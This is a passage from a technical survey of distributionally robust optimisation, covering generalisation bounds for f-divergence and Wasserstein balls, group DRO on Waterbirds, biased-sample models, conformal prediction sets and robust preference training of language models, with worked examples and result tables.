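where w is the vector of coefficients and ζ is the Lipschitz constant. The shift adds only a penalty on w and puts no extra weight on high losses. The algorithm can therefore use a robust estimate of the mean, which resists outliers, wherever it needs an average over the inputs. The paper proves an error of order √ε even if an adversary inspects the data and replaces a share ε of the examples. The drawback is that this ball protects against small movements of the inputs, not against the growth of a hidden minority.

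*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses the robust objective by minimising the loss over reweightings in the ball, instead of maximising it. This gives high-loss examples less weight, which helps if their labels are wrong. In the two-group example, a chi-square radius of 0.06 would be enough to remove the minority entirely.

Wrong labels remain a problem even when the groups are known. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports results for Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Training to minimise the largest group loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% with clean labels, but 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong. The paper's own method, which compares each example with a reference distribution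 for its class instead of relying on the example's loss, was more robust to the wrong labels.

However, mislabelled examples do not always dominate the worst case. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), giving more weight to high-loss images worked better than giving more to random ones, even with 10% or 20% of the training labels wrong. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled images fluctuate during training, while those of under-represented images stay high. This difference would not help against systematic errors, such as annotators consistently mislabelling one kind of image.

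Other papers combine the two kinds of robustness for particular models. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) studies models that predict the time until an event, when the groups are hidden and the data is contaminated. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives guarantees for a single neuron when the groups are known but the labels can be arbitrary.

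### Models that fit the training data perfectly

If the loss on every training example is 0, the average loss is also 0 under every reweighting of those examples. The empirical worst-case risk is therefore 0 at any radius, however badly the model does on new examples from a minority. Large neural networks can often fit their training data this closely, and with many different parameter settings. The robust objective is 0 for all of these settings, so which one training produces depends on the path it takes.

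*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some models this path leads to the ERM solution. The theory covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, with weights that may change at every step. This includes ERM, fixed group weights, and most forms of DRO.

A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows why. Let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and −1, and start from θ = 0. Under squared error, the gradient for each example is a multiple of its input, so θ is always a linear combination of the two inputs. Only one such combination fits both labels, θ = (1, −1, 0). The weights on the examples therefore affect how quickly θ converges to this solution, but don't change the solution.

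In general, the result requires linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to 0. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss goes to 0 if the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. The weights in CVaR and large chi-square balls may not satisfy this condition, because examples with low losses can get a weight of 0. But the worst-case risk is never below the average loss, so if robust training brings the worst-case risk to 0, the average loss also goes to 0 and the conclusion still follows.

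They prove a similar result for fully connected neural networks trained with squared error, provided the weights on the training examples converge to positive values. A very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. On any test input of norm at most 1, its predictions under reweighting and under ERM eventually differ by an amount of order width^{−1/4}.

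The logistic loss never reaches 0, so the parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit. If the weights settle at positive values, the direction of the parameter vector approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap. This classifier doesn't depend on the weights, so ERM finds it too.

These results don't contradict the uniform bounds for robust training, which are uninformative for such large classes. A modeller can still detect the failure by computing the worst-case risk on held-out examples, where the losses are not 0.

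### Regularisation and early stopping

Reweighting matters again if something prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a penalty on the squared distance of the parameters from their starting point. But Zhai and colleagues show that a weak penalty is not enough. For a wide network with squared error, if the training loss still falls below τ, the predictions are within about √τ of those of unregularised ERM. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to reduce training accuracy noticeably, which is consistent with experiments on known groups in which strong regularisation kept worst-group accuracy high.

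The evidence for regularisation is mixed. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style project, regularisation restored some effect of the weights in a two-class image task but not in a task with imbalanced classes.

Another option is to stop training early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. With more weight on the rare classes, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

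They explain this with a simplified two-layer model, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ERM takes √R times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make these times equal. With enough training, both methods still reach the same solution.

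A good point for early stopping is hard to find without validation data from the groups that matter. The theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis also uses fixed weights for known classes, not the changing weights of a divergence ball. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping has helped robust methods on some easy tasks, but point to benchmarks of real applications where it did not give these methods a significant advantage over ERM.

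Changing the loss function can make the weights matter even after a perfect fit. When the loss has an exponential tail, multiplying an example's loss by c is the same as reducing its margin m by log c, because ce^{−m} = e^{−(m − log c)}. This fixed reduction becomes negligible as the margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall like m^{−a}. Multiplying such a loss by c is the same as dividing the margin by c^{1/a}, an effect that does not fade as the margin grows.

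The modeller can also keep most of the network fixed and retrain only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting for this method when the last layer has fewer parameters than there are training examples. Such a layer usually can't fit every example, so some losses remain and the weights affect the solution. Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment had a similar design.

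## Other descriptions of the shifted population

An f-divergence ball includes reweightings that could never occur in practice and excludes any population with new kinds of example. Several methods keep the worst-case objective but define the set of populations differently, usually by assuming more about the shift.

### Balls that contain new inputs

The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples must move to turn one population into another. For an order p of at least 1,

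W_p(P, Q) = inf (E[d(Z, Z′)^p])^{1/p},

where d is a distance between examples and the infimum is over all ways of pairing an example Z from P with an example Z′ from Q. If everyone starts at one point and 1% of people then move ten units away, W_1 is 0.1 and W_2 is 1, but the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite.

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, give an example where this matters. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A safe model has loss 1 everywhere, while a fragile model has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 20, at 1 and above. ERM always selects the fragile model. So does robust training with any f-divergence ball, because reweighting the training inputs cannot put weight on the region where the loss is high. A W_1 ball of radius 0.005, however, allows the 10% of inputs closest to 1 to move up to 1. This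 gives the fragile model a worst-case risk of 2, so robust training with this ball selects the safe model.

Robust training over a Wasserstein ball may not improve performance on a hidden minority. In the two-group example with absolute loss, the worst shift of size r moves everyone r farther from θ, which adds r to the loss of every model. Robust training therefore chooses θ = −1 for every r, just as ERM does.

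### The entropy-integral bound

The worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius r also has a dual formula:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr^p + E_P[φ_λ(Z)] }, where φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(θ; z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p }.

Each example moves to the point where its loss, minus a penalty of λ times the distance moved, is highest. For a fixed λ, the objective is an ordinary average of these penalised losses, so Rademacher bounds apply without the difficulty that the k*-th root causes for f-divergences. The bound must still hold for every model and for every λ that could be chosen from the sample.

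Lee and Raginsky limit the range of λ by assuming that the loss is Lipschitz in the example, with constant ζ. A shift of size r can then raise the expected loss by at most ζr. Since φ_λ is never below the loss, the best λ satisfies λr^p ≤ ζr, so it is at most ζr^{−(p−1)}.

They then cover the models and this range of λ together. Their measure of complexity is the entropy integral

C = ∫ √(log N(u)) du,

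taken over all distances u from 0 upwards, where N(u) is the sup-norm covering number. Combining covers at all scales avoids the extra log n that comes from a single fine cover. If the losses lie between 0 and M and no two examples are more than B apart, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess worst-case risk of the trained model is at most

48C/√n + 48ζB^p/(r^{p−1}√n) + 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

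To compare this with the bound for chi-square balls, suppose the model has 100 parameters and M = ζB = GD, where G is the Lipschitz constant in the parameters and D is the diameter of the parameter set. At p = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound falls below M at about 360,000 examples, close to the 370,000 from the tighter chi-square proof. At p = 2 with r = B/100, it does so at about 29 million examples.

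The increase comes from the factor r^{−(p−1)}, which tends to infinity as r falls to 0 even though the problem then becomes ordinary learning. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticises this behaviour and also notes that the version of the bound without r does not reduce to the ordinary bound at r = 0.

Another theorem by Lee and Raginsky does not require every model in the class to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. It only requires one model whose loss at z is at most a constant times d(z, z_0)^p for a fixed point z_0. This model serves as a benchmark for rejecting fragile ones. The bound still shrinks like n^{−1/2}, but now contains a factor of 1 + (B/r)^p.

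### Setting the Wasserstein radius from unlabelled data

Lee and Raginsky also apply their method to a known target population from which the modeller has inputs but no labels. They assume that an invertible map, such as one describing a sensor's drift, turns each training input into a target input without changing the distribution of its label. If this map is also an optimal transport map between the two input distributions, then W_p(P, Q) equals the Wasserstein distance between those distributions, which the modeller can estimate.

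She sets the radius r to the estimate plus an allowance for sampling error. With d inputs and d above 2p, this allowance shrinks only like n^{−1/d}. (The paper gives the exponent as p/d, which is correct only for p = 1.) The bound on the target's excess risk is 2ζr plus terms that vanish as n grows.

This does not show an advantage over ERM. Any model's expected loss differs between P and Q by at most ζW_1(P, Q), so ERM's excess risk on Q is at most its excess risk on P plus 2ζW_1(P, Q). The 2ζW_1(P, Q) term is no larger than the leading term in the bound for robust training.

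### Bounds that do not depend on the radius

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* removes the factor r^{−(p−1)} and allows other penalties for movement. Its main application is adversarial training, which prepares a model for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. Each input can move up to a distance δ without penalty, and the penalty for moving further depends on the extra distance. Labels cannot change.

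The paper assumes that losses are bounded and Lipschitz in the input, and that the transport cost of any permitted move is bounded. The cost must also grow faster than linearly near δ or start with a positive slope. When λ is very large, moving an input beyond δ rarely increases the loss by more than the penalty for the move, and the transformed loss approaches a limit that doesn't depend on λ. Adding this limit to the cover accounts for all large values of λ at once, so the bound doesn't require r to be above some minimum.

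For classes with a finite entropy integral, the excess worst-case risk shrinks at the rate n^{−1/2} at every radius. Covering λ adds about as much complexity as q more parameters if the transport cost grows like the q-th power of the extra distance, and adds none if movement is strictly limited to δ. In the example with 100 parameters, the bound for the strict limit becomes informative at about 930,000 examples.

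The paper's other main result combines movement with reweighting, through the divergence

D(Q‖P) = inf over Q′ of { D_f(Q′‖P) + C(Q′, Q) }.

Here the shift first reweights P to give Q′, then moves examples to give Q at a total transport cost of C(Q′, Q). The ball can therefore contain distributions with both a larger minority and new inputs, but both changes count towards the same radius.

This result covers only classification, where the set of labels is finite. The dual formula now divides the loss by λ, which can be close to 0. The proof can handle small λ because every input can move, at a bounded transport cost, to the worst input with the same label. If every label has positive probability, a minimum share of the examples can therefore reach the highest loss in the population. With continuous labels, the examples that share the worst label could have probability zero.

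For suitable costs, the error is of order √(log n/n) for both KL and the Cressie–Read divergences with k above 1. Rates for plain f-divergence balls are slow because the sample may not contain high losses. Here, the modeller can find those losses by taking the supremum over inputs, provided that it can be computed.

The constants depend heavily on the probability of the rarest label. Suppose that probability is 1%, the largest cost of movement is 1, and the proof's lower limit on label frequencies is 0.5%. With k = 2 and a million examples, one error term alone is then about 0.55 times the range of the loss.

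### Known groups

If the modeller knows the groups, she can limit the set of populations to changes in their sizes. Suppose that P is a mixture of m groups with distributions P_1, …, P_m. Group distributionally robust training protects against every other mixture of them. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so its largest value is the loss of the worst single group:

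max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; Z)].

The guarantee covers any change in the groups' shares, including a group becoming the whole population, but no change within a group.

A finite-sample bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over groups and models. Suppose the sample contains n_g examples from group g, and losses lie between 0 and M. For a list of N models, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of every model on every group is within

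M √(log(2mN/δ)/(2n_g))

of its expected loss. The excess worst-group risk of the trained model is at most twice the largest of these errors. For an infinite class, N is the length of an ε-cover, and each error rises by 2ε.

The bound depends mainly on the size of the smallest group and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. With four groups, the smallest having 56 examples, the error for one fixed classifier is at most 21 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 400 groups and the same minimum size, the bound would be 29 points.

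These are the Waterbirds group sizes used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They defined groups by combining the label with an attribute that usually predicts it, such as the background of a bird photograph. They fine-tuned image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a language network on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in percent, first for ERM and then for group training.

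| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted nearly every training example, and group training made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods performed similarly in this setting, although their table shows a 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

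Stronger regularisation prevented a perfect fit, and the methods differed in which examples they got wrong. ERM fitted the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy fell on both image tasks. Group training kept every group's training accuracy fairly high, and this carried over to the test data. Its average accuracy was usually 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's.

Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. For the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, with C tuned. This term depends on group size in the same way as the union bound.

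### Biased samples

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, drop the assumption in marginal robust training that the label's distribution given the input stays fixed. They limit how far that distribution can shift and allow almost any shift in the inputs. They do this because a modeller can often see how the inputs differ and correct for it, but cannot see the effect of unmeasured causes. For example, people with anxiety may be more likely to answer an online health survey than others of the same age and education.

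Let S = 1 mean that the training population includes a person from the target population Q. The model of sampling bias requires

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X) ≤ Γ

for some Γ ≥ 1. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of the label given the input is the inverse of this fraction, so it also lies between 1/Γ and Γ. At Γ = 2, an outcome with probability 10% at some input in the training population has a probability between 5% and 20% in the target.

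The worst reweighting at each input gives weight Γ to the highest losses, which make up a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of cases, and weight 1/Γ to the rest. The worst-case conditional risk is therefore 1/Γ times the mean loss plus 1 − 1/Γ times the CVaR at α = 1/(Γ + 1). To estimate it, Sahoo and colleagues replace CVaR's single threshold η with a function a(X) and minimise the average of

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)a(X) + (Γ − 1/Γ)(ℓ − a(X))_+

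over both the prediction rule and a. They fit the two functions jointly with neural networks. If the classes are flexible enough, the solution is the best one at every input separately, so the modeller doesn't need to know the target's distribution of inputs. For a restricted class she does, because the rule must then trade off one input against another.

The objective is an ordinary average, so standard uniform bounds apply. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and M, each term in the average lies between 0 and ΓM. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n examples is then within ΓM√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) of its expectation for all N pairs of prediction rules and threshold functions at once. Sahoo and colleagues prove guarantees for classes that grow with the sample size, assuming that the best robust rule is sufficiently smooth.

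They use a small example to show why the bias limit should apply at each input separately. The input X is 1 for three quarters of people and 0 for the rest. The label is ±4 when X = 0 and ±10 when X = 1, and it is positive with probability 2/3 in both cases. The table gives the best predictions under squared error when the limit applies to the label given the input, and when it applies to inputs and labels jointly.

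| Γ | Given the input: X = 0 | Given the input: X = 1 | Jointly: X = 0 | Jointly: X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The sample may over-represent positive labels at both inputs, so a cautious modeller would move both predictions towards 0. But the joint version never changes the prediction at X = 0, because losses are larger at X = 1 and the worst shift therefore gives everyone at X = 0 the same low weight.

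Sahoo and colleagues compared the two versions on hospital data with simulated shifts and on a real pair of health surveys. They trained on an online survey with a low response rate and tested on a telephone survey with a higher one. In both settings, limiting the bias at each input gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the target population. The modeller still has to choose Γ from outside knowledge.

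### Prediction sets

A model that returns a set of possible labels can allow for a shift by returning larger sets. In conformal prediction, the modeller computes a score, such as the size of the prediction error, for each of n held-out examples. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at most the k-th smallest held-out score. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label.

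*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi, 2020) gives a method for sizing prediction sets so that they contain the true label at a desired rate, called the coverage, for every population in an f-divergence ball around the training population. A true label outside the set is an error under 0–1 loss, so a miss rate of p on the training population can rise to p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) in a chi-square ball of radius ρ. To guarantee 90% coverage after any shift within the ball, the modeller finds the p that makes this worst-case miss rate 10% and aims for coverage 1 − p on the training population.

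| Radius ρ | Coverage needed on P | Fewest held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 118 |
| 4.5 | 99.9% | 918 |

With fewer held-out examples than this, the set has to include every label. With enough, k is (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up. Coverage on P, averaged over repeated held-out samples, is then at least k/(n + 1). Since worst-case coverage is a convex function of coverage on P, average worst-case coverage is at least 90% by Jensen's inequality.

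This guarantee has no error term that shrinks with n, and it doesn't need a uniform bound over models because the held-out examples weren't used in training. However, a poor model can satisfy it by returning very large sets. Cauchois and colleagues also propose ways to estimate ρ from variation within the available data.

### Topics in language modelling

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues applied CVaR to topics instead of individual sentences, because ordinary CVaR training would concentrate on unusual sentences that no model predicts well. They sorted the training text into topics automatically and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics in which no topic's share exceeded 1/α times its original share. They also subtracted a baseline loss for each topic, so that training didn't focus on topics just because they were harder to predict.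 When the training text mixed Yelp reviews with news and the test text was only reviews, their method reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

### Robust preference training

More recent work applies DRO to preference training, which adjusts a language model towards responses that people prefer. The model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied the training data. Xu and colleagues (2025) and Mandal and colleagues (2025) developed robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

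Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start from another method, REBEL. In each round, the current model π_t generates two responses, a and a′, to each prompt x, and a reward model gives the difference Δr between their scores. REBEL then fits a new model π_θ by least squares, with loss

( (1/s) [log(π_θ(a|x)/π_t(a|x)) − log(π_θ(a′|x)/π_t(a′|x))] − Δr )²,

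where s is the step size. The robust versions minimise the largest expected loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball. The ball's centre is the round's joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and reward differences, so it allows all of these to shift together.

The theory assumes that rewards and log-probabilities (apart from normalisation) are each linear in d known features. It also needs a coverage condition. Let v be the difference between the features of the two responses. In every round and for every population in the ball, all eigenvalues of E[vvᵀ] must be above some κ > 0.

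The coverage condition is hard to satisfy when the ball is large. If the model gives the same response twice for some prompts, v = 0 for those prompts, so a ball that includes them as a subpopulation violates the condition.

### From n^{−1/4} to n^{−1/2}

For all three balls, Sahu and Wells first prove a slow rate for the parameter error. They use covering numbers to show that the empirical and true worst-case risks differ by at most the order of √(d log n/n) for every model. The coverage condition makes the worst-case risk strongly convex, so a model at distance e from the best one has an excess risk of at least κe²/s². So e² is at most of the order of √(d log n/n), and the bound on e shrinks only like n^{−1/4}.

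Sahu and Wells also find a gap in the earlier proofs for robust DPO. Those proofs bound the error for a fixed model and a fixed dual variable, then apply the bound to ones chosen using the data. This step requires a uniform bound, which they prove by covering the set of models and, for Wasserstein and KL, the dual variable.

For KL, they then improve the rate with a localised Rademacher argument, which considers only models near the best one. A model at distance e from the best one has similar losses on each example, so the random error in comparing the two is only of order e√(d/n). Training can select that model only if this error outweighs its excess risk, which is of order e². The trained model's distance from the best one is therefore at most of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and shrinks like n^{−1/2}.

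For Wasserstein balls, they get the same rate by bounding the error in the gradient at the best model, a bound that must hold uniformly only over the one-dimensional dual variable. They conjecture that the fast rate also holds for chi-square. Duchi and Namkoong's Theorem 11 already gives n^{−1/2} for chi-square in the limit of large samples, under its own regularity conditions, so the open question is about finite samples.

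Sahu and Wells's conclusion that robustness makes estimation no harder statistically holds only for the convergence rate. Their KL bound on the squared error contains the factor e^{2K/λ_0}, where K is the largest loss and λ_0 is an assumed lower limit on the multiplier λ. With K = 4 and λ_0 = 0.5, this factor is about 9 million. The lower limit also excludes λ near 0, where rare losses make the worst-case risk over a KL ball very hard to estimate.

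The chi-square theory covers only small balls because it assumes that no example's weight falls to zero. Under this assumption, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation.

The chi-square algorithm is meant to use Duchi and Namkoong's dual formula, but the paper prints the multiplier as √(2ρ) instead of √(1 + 2ρ). Below ρ = 0.5, the printed objective falls without limit as η decreases, so it has no minimum. At ρ = 0.5 it reduces to the average loss, and above 0.5 it gives the worst-case risk for a radius of ρ − 0.5. An implementation of the printed formula would therefore give less protection than its stated radius suggests.

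### Experiments with robust preference training

Sahu and Wells ran three experiments, all on small models. In one, they trained GPT-2 on a reward that gave weight 0.1 to anger and 0.9 to fear, then varied the weights at test time. Performance under ordinary DPO and REBEL fell steadily as the weights moved away from the training values. It fell less under the robust versions of REBEL, and the chi-square version was the most stable.

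Another test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on combinations of quality scores and evaluated on five scores, three of which had not been used in training. The robust versions again did better on those three scores. The two tests used only 64 and 128 prompts.

Changing the reward weights can move the test population outside the ball. If the reward model always gives the same score to the same response, new weights give the same pair of responses a different Δr. That combination of pair and Δr may have probability zero in training, which would make the KL and chi-square divergences infinite.

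The remaining experiment trained Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters on one set of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate dataset of human preferences. The win rate is the percentage of test pairs for which training made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
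| DPO, Wasserstein | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO, KL | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-square | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Every robust version had a win rate 1.3 to 3.5 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's, with reported uncertainties of about 1 to 1.6 points. According to the paper's caption, all versions of REBEL beat all versions of DPO, but ordinary REBEL did slightly worse than DPO with KL at both sizes. The win rate measures how well a model ranks existing responses, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses the model writes.

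The training methods were approximations too. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which is known to match the worst-case objective when the radius shrinks like 1/√n. The KL version fixes how sharply the weights rise with the loss rather than the radius of the ball, so the radius changes during training. These results support reweighting and gradient penalties as practical techniques, but they do not test the guarantees for a ball of fixed size.
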